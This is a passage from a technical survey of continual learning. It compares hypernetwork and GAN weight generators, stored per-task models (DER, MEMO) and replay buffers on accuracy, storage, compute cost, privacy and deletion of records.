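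GAMM is a generative adversarial network, which means that two networks train against each other. The first generates chunks of weights from random input, and the second learns to distinguish them from chunks of the sampled networks. When a new task arrives, the previous generator supplies chunks for all the old tasks. A new generator starts from random weights and trains on these chunks together with the new task's. Its loss includes the penalty

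E‖G_new(z, c) − G_old(z, c)‖²,

where z is the random input and c identifies the task and chunk. This is essentially von Oswald and colleagues' penalty, applied to a generator with a random input.

Kang and Choi compared GAMM with the hypernetwork and with two methods that stored 100 examples per class. When GAMM isn't given a task label, it generates every task's network and uses the most confident one.

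| Method | Split CIFAR-10, label | Split CIFAR-10, no label | Split CIFAR-100, label | Split CIFAR-100, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 86.0% | 20.2% | 56.4% | 9.8% |
| Experience replay | 88.6% | 50.3% | 80.9% | 31.8% |
| Hypernetwork | 94.5% | 56.7% | 86.5% | 41.6% |
| GAMM | 96.7% | 78.5% | 87.2% | 44.8% |

With a label, GAMM's accuracy on old tasks later fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the hypernetwork's fell by almost as little. Kang and Choi argue that GAMM learns new tasks better because it trains each task's network freely before the generator has to reproduce it, whereas a hypernetwork has to learn the new task and preserve the old ones at the same time. Consistent with this, GAMM was more accurate just after learning, but by only 0.7 points on Split CIFAR-100. Without the label, GAMM's accuracy on that benchmark halves, although the generator still produces good weights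 for every task.

Kang and Choi also argue that weights are simpler to remember than images. They sorted each kind of data into ten groups and measured how much of the total variance lay between the groups, which was 4% for CIFAR-10 images and 90% for weights. The comparison seems unfair because each group of images contained different photographs of one class, while each group of weights contained samples of the same chunk of the same Bayesian network, which resemble one another by construction.

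GAMM's networks were small enough that a generator may not have been necessary. For Split CIFAR-100, Kang and Choi shrank the target network to 4% of the size of ResNet-18, or about 450,000 weights. Ten such networks would take up 4.5 million numbers, less than the generator's 5.1 million. For Split CIFAR-10, saving the five networks would have taken less than half the generator's space and ruled out any forgetting.

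### Generating adapters

Later systems mostly generate low-rank adapters instead of whole networks. *CLASP* (Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) applies von Oswald and colleagues' penalty to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. Each task is a new object or style, shown in four to seven pictures. One hypernetwork with 26 million parameters generates the adapter for every task, and the penalty limits changes to the adapters for earlier tasks.

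A similarity score from an image-recognition model measured how closely the generated images resembled the original pictures. Average forgetting over ten tasks was 0.006 on this scale, compared with 0.136 for ordinary sequential training. Longer sequences of tasks gave worse results on the first ten.

| Source of the adapters | Similarity for the first ten tasks |
|---|---|
| CLASP after 10 tasks | 0.617 |
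| CLASP after 50 tasks | 0.557 |
| CLASP after 100 tasks | 0.531 |
| A separately trained adapter for each task | 0.595 |

The score after 100 tasks comes from images that followed the text prompt more closely, so forgetting may not explain all of the final drop in the score.

The generated adapters were better than separate ones at first, perhaps because the tasks share the hypernetwork, but they were worse by 50 tasks. Gromski and colleagues calculate that for up to 61 tasks, storing one adapter per task, at the size a rival method uses, takes less space than storing the hypernetwork. So in this experiment, the hypernetwork saves space only on sequences so long that its adapters for early tasks have become worse than stored copies. It also needs the identity of the object or style the user wants as an input.

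*META-UCF* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one hypernetwork to generate adapters for language models such as Llama-3-8B. On a sequence of 15 tasks, its average accuracy was 70.7% and its forgetting 11.5%, compared with 63.8% and 15.0% for an adapter trained with replay. Replacing the generator with a fixed adapter gave 64.9% and 17.0%.

Like MERLIN, META-UCF still relies on stored examples. It computes a task's embedding by averaging the frozen language model's internal features over a few examples from a replay buffer. No term in its loss keeps the adapters for old tasks from changing. Xiao and colleagues instead use a loss meant to push the embeddings of different tasks apart, and they report that removing it lowers the score by 1.5 points on a five-task sequence. This is puzzling because the loss, as they define it, depends only on the frozen model. Training the hypernetwork cannot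 change it, so it should have no effect.

*HyLoVQA* (2026), which answers questions about images, generates an adapter for each input instead of each task. Its hypernetwork uses reference points retrieved from a memory.

A correctly generated adapter doesn't always determine the model's answer. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026), Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested a hypernetwork that turns a passage of text into an adapter for Qwen3-8B. They chose facts that the model knew and contradicted each with two different false statements, one in the prompt and one in the adapter. The model followed the prompt in 57% of cases, the adapter in 27% and its original knowledge in 9%. Swapping the two statements barely changed these proportions. The hypernetwork did not learn a sequence of tasks in this experiment, but the result suggests that a system could preserve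 an adapter perfectly and still give an answer that contradicts it.

### How the generator's errors grow

Errors can accumulate even with a strong penalty, because the system saves a new copy of the generator before each task, and that copy regenerates the old weights with the errors from earlier tasks included. If each new task shifts one old weight by 0.001 in the same direction, the weight is off by 0.05 after fifty tasks, although the penalty never measures a deviation above 0.001. Comparing with the original weights would prevent this drift, but the system would have to store them, which the generator was meant to avoid.

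GAMM has the same problem, since each generator learns from the one before. After the five tasks of Split CIFAR-10, the mean squared error in the first task's weights was below 0.001 in every chunk. The error evidently did little harm to accuracy, but five tasks are too few to show how it grows.

The harm an error does also depends on its direction. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, leaves its outputs unchanged, so two networks can do the same thing with very different weights. Suppose a network has two hidden units that set negative values to zero. The first unit's input and output weights are both 1, and the second's are both −1. This network returns its input unchanged, and so does the version with the units swapped. But averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight 0, so the output is always 0. A generator that blends good networks can therefore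 produce a useless one, unless the networks come from the same training run, as GAMM's do, or the generator learns not to blend such versions.

The evidence from other weight generators is mixed. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that four of them mostly produced near copies or averages of the networks they had trained on. Parameter replay needs copies, although the paper presents this result as a failure to generalize. A bigger concern is that one of the generators, an autoencoder like MERLIN's, could not reproduce its training networks without losing accuracy. The networks it generated scored 57.5%, compared with 65.2% for the originals, even though the generator had 223 million parameters. A similar loss might be one reason MERLIN's classifiers need fine-tuning.

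The method that produced averages was trained on successive versions of one network from a single run. GAMM's training networks are similar, so GAMM may do little more than reproduce one average network per task. That would be enough to retain the tasks but would not require adversarial training.

Larger networks are harder to reproduce accurately. MERLIN's classifier for Split CIFAR-100 had 34,997 weights, about 1/300 as many as a standard ResNet-18, but Joseph and Balasubramanian still had to divide them into small chunks. When they increased the chunk size from 100 weights to 2,000, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.5% on Permuted MNIST and from 40.9% to 37.8% on Split Mini-ImageNet. They suspect that larger chunks need a more powerful VAE, which would take up more of the space that the generator is meant to save.

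## Examples and models compared on storage, computing time and privacy

A weight generator saves space only if the models it replaces would have taken up a lot. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the storage needed for a model with that needed for training examples. Its network for the CIFAR-100 photographs, a ResNet-32, has 463,504 parameters, which take up 1.85 MB at four bytes each. A CIFAR photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three one-byte color values each, or 3,072 bytes. One stored model therefore takes up as much space as 603 photographs.

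If each task has ten classes, one model takes up as much space as 60 photographs per class, so a typical buffer of 20 per class needs a third of the space of one model per task. After 1,000 tasks, the models would fill 1.85 GB, about 12 times the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. But each model takes up only 12% as much space as the 5,000 training photographs for a ten-class CIFAR-100 task.

The exchange rate depends on the kind of data.

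| Stored parameters | Size | Examples that fit in the same space |
|---|---|---|
| MOML's network for one sine wave (1,761 parameters) | 7 KB | 880 points on the wave |
| ResNet-32 | 1.85 MB | 603 CIFAR photographs |
| ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) | 44.7 MB | 297 uncompressed photographs of 224 × 224 pixels |
| Rank-16 adapter for a large language model | 33.6 MB | 8.4 million tokens of text |

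The adapter in the last row changes four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 entries in each of 32 layers. Each matrix needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 new parameters, so the 128 matrices need 16.8 million, which take about 34 MB at two bytes each. A task with 5,000 training texts of 500 tokens each, at four bytes per token, would take 10 MB, less than a third of the adapter's space. The most compact adapters, such as those of Rahimi Azghan and colleagues with 147,000 parameters, take the space of about 150 such texts.

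EWC's two extra numbers per weight would cost a ResNet-32 the space of about 1,200 CIFAR photographs, however many tasks it learned.

### Spending the same budget on examples or on models

Zhou and colleagues used this exchange rate to compare methods fairly in class-incremental learning. Their main example of a method that stores models is dynamically expandable representation (DER), which is different from the earlier DER that stores logits. When a task arrives, DER freezes its existing networks, adds a new one, and joins the features from all the networks into one list. A single classifier uses this list to choose among all the classes.

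That classifier has to learn to tell old classes from new ones, so DER also stores at least 2,000 photographs. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the rest of the budget once the system has a basic buffer, rather than models alone with examples alone.

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the largest memory budget was 23.5 MB, counting a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. DER used it to store ten ResNet-32 networks and 2,000 photographs, while methods that store only examples used it for one ResNet-32 and 7,431 photographs. At smaller budgets, the example-only methods stored fewer photographs and DER used ten smaller networks. The main score averaged the accuracies measured after each task on all classes seen so far.

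The extra photographs raised the score of iCaRL, which stores examples, from 62% to 70%. At equal storage, most of DER's published lead of ten points or more disappeared, with DER scoring 71.5% and iCaRL 70.9%.

With the smallest memory budget, 7.6 MB, the methods that store examples did better than DER, but from 12.4 MB upward DER did better. At 7.6 MB, each of DER's networks had only two convolutional layers and did poorly even on the first task. DER did worse there because its networks were too weak to learn the classes well, which is a different problem from forgetting.

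12.4 MB is not a general threshold. With 20 tasks instead of ten, the budget rose to 41 MB, and DER scored lower than even plain replay (69.5% against 70.6%). The table compares the size of one network with that of the photographs from one later task. It also compares DER with the best of three methods that store examples: plain replay, iCaRL and WA, which adds a correction for the classifier's bias toward new classes. ImageNet100 is a set of larger photographs from 100 classes.

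| Benchmark | Network size relative to one task's photographs | Best method that stores only examples | DER | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of 5 classes | 24% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes first, then 5 at a time | 24% | 66.0% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks of 10 classes | 12% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet100, 50 classes first, then 5 at a time | 5% | 65.9% | 76.4% | 77.3% |
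| ImageNet, 10 tasks of 100 classes | 0.2% | 59.9% | 68.4% | 68.1% |

DER's lead is largest where a network takes up little space compared with the data it learned from. That makes sense, because the same space would hold only a small fraction of the old photographs. This ratio cannot be the whole explanation, since DER was also ahead in one of the two settings where it was 24%. In that setting, DER's first network learned from half of all the classes, which probably gave the later networks better features to build on.

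The ImageNet results also depend on how photograph storage is counted. Zhou and colleagues count each photograph as 150,528 bytes, its uncompressed size, although people usually store photographs as much smaller JPEG files. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on ImageNet100 with ten tasks, and its results allow a rough check. DER scored 72.0% with 20 photographs per class. If compression shrank each photograph to a tenth of its size, DER's nine extra networks would take the space of about 267 more photographs per class. Plain replay scored 76.9% with 300 per class, so compression could reverse the result. If DER also stored its weights in two bytes each instead of four, without losing accuracy, the two methods would be about level.

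Methods described as storing no old data can still use more disk space than methods that store examples. Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation*, measured disk use on CIFAR-100. Two such methods, LDC and ADC, used 46 and 44 MB because they save an old copy of the whole network, while methods that store 20 photographs per class used 6.2 MB. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, name inconsistent accounting of memory as one of three common assumptions that make methods look better than they are. They found that many methods lose a lot of accuracy when experiments drop these assumptions.

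### MEMO: storing only the late layers

Many of DER's stored parameters are close to duplicates. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks as DER does and compared the features they computed from the same images. The early layers of all ten networks computed very similar features, while the late layers differed from task to task. When a single network learned the tasks in sequence, its early layers also had smaller gradients and changed less than its late layers.

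The MEMO method keeps one set of early layers for all tasks and adds only a new final group of layers for each task. For ten tasks on CIFAR-100, this reduces the size of the networks from 17.7 MB to 13.8 MB, leaving room for 1,312 more photographs. MEMO scored higher than DER on every benchmark in the table except the last, where it was 0.3 points behind.

Storing the last two groups of layers for each task gave slightly better accuracy than storing only the last one when both versions had the same number of photographs. But when both used the same total storage, it was better to store one group and use the space saved for more photographs.

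Sharing layers weakens the protection that a frozen network provides. If the early layers keep learning, the frozen late layers no longer receive the inputs they were trained on. If the early layers are frozen too, the system preserves its first classes better but has more trouble learning new ones. On CIFAR-100, freezing the early layers was better than training them only when the first task had more than about 20 classes. Stored examples help when the early layers keep learning, because training on those examples pulls the layers back toward features that still work for the old classes.

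### Storage prices and training prices

Memory budgets of a few megabytes are realistic for a small device, but hard to justify in a data center. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) compares the costs of storage and training for CLEAR, a large continual learning benchmark. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the whole dataset costs no more than six cents a month. A single training run on it costs about $100, which would pay for well over a century of storage.

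They therefore removed the limit on storage and limited computing instead. In one experiment, a network already trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs received another 1.2 million from 1,000 new classes, in 20 steps of 60,000. The system could store every photograph, but at each step it could make only 400 updates with 1,500 photographs each, or 600,000 in all. That was 40% of the data seen so far at the fifth step and 25% at the last.

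Prabhu and colleagues tested several ways of choosing examples, matching the old model's outputs and correcting the classifier, and none did better than drawing photographs uniformly at random from everything stored. The gap grew as the computing budget shrank, and the result held with 200 steps instead of 20. An elaborate method uses part of the same budget for its own calculations. Choosing examples by clustering, for instance, left time for only 200 updates per step instead of 400. The study left out most methods that add networks, so its results are weak evidence about stored models.

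Disk storage is so cheap that its price alone does not favor examples over models. At the same rate, a thousand ResNet-32 networks would cost about four cents a month to store. Fast memory does favor examples, because a system can leave old examples on a disk and fetch a few for each batch, but it needs a stored model in the processor's memory whenever it runs or updates that model. MOML's version 1 therefore needs only a few stored models in fast memory at a time, while version 2 needs all of them.

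GEM has a similar problem, although it stores examples. Its network has 1.1 million parameters, so at four bytes per number the gradients for 19 old tasks take 84 MB. A-GEM uses a single reference gradient, which takes 4.4 MB.

### When there is room for plenty of examples

Because a cloud machine with eight A100 processors costs over $30 an hour, while storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month, Cho and colleagues tested whether the usual ranking of methods holds when the buffer is large. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, they varied the buffer from 20 photographs per class, the usual size, to 400, which is 80% of the data. FOSTER is another method that adds parameters, but it keeps the model at twice its original size however many tasks arrive.

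| Photographs per class | Plain replay | DER | FOSTER | Weight Space Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.6% | 64.0% | 66.2% | 52.2% |
| 80 | 63.8% | 70.1% | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| 200 | 71.6% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| 400 | 75.7% | 75.6% | 77.3% | 77.7% |

With 20 photographs per class, storing extra networks scores more than 15 points higher than plain replay. With 400, plain replay matches DER and scores less than two points below FOSTER, which takes four to five times as long to train.

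Larger buffers also made the network worse at learning new tasks. By the tenth task, a buffer with 200 photographs per class adds 18,000 old photographs to the 5,000 new ones, so most of each update comes from data the network already fits. Starting from the old weights can then be a disadvantage. With 60% of the old data in the buffer, training a new network from scratch for each task scored 76.0%, while continuing to train the old network with replay scored 73.3%. With 40%, continuing was still better (71.6% against 70.0%).

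Cho and colleagues' own method, Weight Space Consolidation, is designed to keep the advantages of continuing while making the network easier to change.

1. Save the current weights, then train on new and stored examples for a quarter of the usual time.
2. Score each weight by the size and consistency of its recent gradients. Leave the top 20% alone and move all the others halfway back to their saved values.
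3. Train for the remaining time while keeping a running average of the weights, and use the average as the final model.

The second step is meant to restore the ability to learn, which is surprising because it moves the weights back toward the old solution. With 200 photographs per class, plain replay scored 71.6%, replay with this step 70.8%, replay with averaging 72.3%, and replay with both 73.6%. The step therefore seems to help only when combined with averaging. Averaging alone gave a modest gain, which makes it a little more plausible that some of MOML's advantage also comes from averaging recent weights.

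The evidence from language models is weaker. Cho and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on eight tasks in sequence. Their method, Weight Space Consolidation, had the highest average score, 0.46, when the buffer held 60% of the old data, but two ways of merging separately trained models reached 0.45. Accuracy on one of the eight tasks ranged from 0% to 57% across methods and buffer sizes, enough to shift an average by 0.07. The difference in memory is clearer, because merging the models at the end required holding all eight in the processors' memory, whereas Weight Space Consolidation needed space for two.

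### Paying during training or at every prediction

Replay adds computing time during training but not afterward, because the finished network is the same size as one trained without a buffer. The added time depends on whether the system draws a fixed number of old examples per batch or goes through the whole buffer on every pass. Cho and colleagues went through the whole buffer, and training their language model on all eight tasks took 138 minutes without replay, 315 minutes with a fifth of the old data and 449 minutes with four fifths. If they had drawn a fixed number per batch, a larger buffer would have taken no longer.

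Storing models can add computing time during both training and prediction. After ten tasks, DER runs ten networks for every prediction. It also runs all ten while training on the tenth task, though nine are frozen and need no backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so training on the tenth task takes about four times as much computing per photograph as training a single network. MEMO avoids part of this extra computing because it runs the shared early layers only once. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of running times, plain replay was the fastest method, although they describe all the methods as on the same scale.

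A task label removes most of the extra computation at prediction time for a system that stores several networks, because the system can run one network and leave the others on disk. Without a label, it has to run a router or several models. Replay in a network with one shared classifier avoids this extra computation. For a system that will make many millions of predictions, the computation per prediction is likely to matter more than any computation the replay buffer adds to training.

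### Compressed examples

Storage is scarce on a microcontroller. *AHC* (2026) describes an object-detection system for such chips that stores a summary of each image instead of the image. It averages the features from one layer over all positions in the image and compresses the result to ten numbers. This reduces an example from about 6 KB to about 88 bytes. The paper says that thousands of examples then fit into 100 KB, but at 88 bytes each the limit is 1,136. The system's two buffers have room for 6,000 examples in total, which would need 528 KB.

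Unlike stored images, stored features go out of date if the network's early layers change, because the same image would then produce different features. Training on stored features also can't correct those early layers, because the features enter the network after them. Zhou and colleagues tested a method that stores features and adapts them to the changing network, and found it less accurate than storing images.

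Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by storing artificial images, which the current network can process from its first layer onward. Their method, ProtoCore, adjusts an image until the network's features for it match the average features of a real class. During later training, it adds random noise to the stored image's features to imitate the variety within the class.

On CIFAR-100, ProtoCore used 0.26 MB of storage and 6.6 hours of computing, while iCaRL used 6.2 MB and 0.9 hours. At the prices Prabhu and colleagues quote, the saved space is worth about a hundredth of a cent a month, and the extra hours would cost about $17. ProtoCore's 0.26 MB has room for at most one uncompressed image per class. With one image per class and ten tasks, its final accuracy was 18.3%, below the 25.9% iCaRL reached with 20 real photographs per class. ProtoCore needed five images per class to reach 31.2%. The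 0.26 MB evidently also leaves out the pretrained decoder that ProtoCore uses to produce the images.

ProtoCore's results are more convincing on long sequences. On 100 tasks from ImageNet, it reached 9.0% with five images per class, compared with 6.0% for the best method using 20 real photographs per class, though both figures are very low. Adding one artificial image per class to 20 real ones gave 14.2%, so artificial images may be more useful as a supplement to a buffer than as a replacement. With artificial images, storage still grows in proportion to the number of classes when the number of examples per class is fixed, as the supplement to *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* points out.

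### What each memory reveals about the data

A replay buffer stores personal data unaltered, so anyone with access to a buffer of medical notes can read the notes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people expect a learning system not to save their personal information for later rehearsal.

An artificial image could compromise privacy even if it is not identical to a real one. In face recognition, for example, each class is one person, and an image built to match the average features of the class could be a recognizable picture of that person. Being different from real images is therefore not enough to preserve privacy, contrary to what Nguyen and colleagues argue.

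Parameters can also reveal training data. In the two-weight model, the gradient on task A's only example is always a multiple of the input, so training moves the weights along the input's direction. Someone who knows that the weights went from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can conclude that the two input values were equal. If they also know that the target was 2, they can work out that the input was (1, 1).

MOML's stored models can come close to this case. After the first visit to a task, u_i is the meta-model plus one gradient step on K examples. If K is 1, anyone with both u_i and the meta-model from that moment can calculate the gradient on that single example. In LocalMOML, clients never send out the stored models, but they do send out their trained copies of the meta-model.

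When a model is trained on many examples over many steps, each example's contribution to the model becomes harder to separate from the others. Large models can still reproduce individual records. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages each appeared in only one training document.

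A buffer that holds 1% of the data exposes those records completely and none of the others. A stored model may hold traces of every record it learned from, but an attacker usually cannot recover most of them. Replay also increases the risk of leaks from the model itself, because the network tends to memorize the stored examples. Encrypting or deleting the buffer later does not remove those examples from the weights.

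### Deleting one person's record

It is easy to find and delete a record in a buffer, but much harder to remove its influence from a trained network, because no particular weight corresponds to that record. In the two-weight model, deleting task A's example from the buffer leaves the weights at (1, 1). The sure way to remove the influence is to retrain without the record, but a lifelong learner has usually discarded most of the data needed to do so.

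Using a separate model for each task limits how much must be discarded or retrained when a record has to be removed. If a task's adapter is the only component that learned from the record, the developer can delete the adapter and lose only that task, or retrain it if the rest of the task's data is still available. In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for deletion in general. They divide the training data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that removing a record means retraining only one model.

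Many methods that share knowledge between tasks do not keep each task's model separate. Deleting an early column of a progressive network breaks the later columns that use its features. Similarly, a merged adapter can be subtracted only if a separate copy of it was kept.

Methods that regenerate old material can preserve information from a record after it has been deleted. Von Oswald and colleagues' penalty trains a hypernetwork to keep producing the old weights, which still carry any influence the record had on them. A language model that generates its own replay text may reproduce a memorized passage, and the next model is then trained on it.

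Exact deletion is possible in a model that depends on the data only through sums, such as Tong and colleagues' router. In a version with one feature h, one target y and no penalty, the best weight is Σhy / Σh². Two records, (h, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 2), give sums of 6 and 5 and a weight of 1.2. To delete the second record, the system subtracts 4 from each sum, which leaves 2 and 1 and a weight of 2, the same weight that training on the first record alone would give. But the system needs the record's values to subtract them, so it must have kept the record, or the person who wants it deleted must supply it again.
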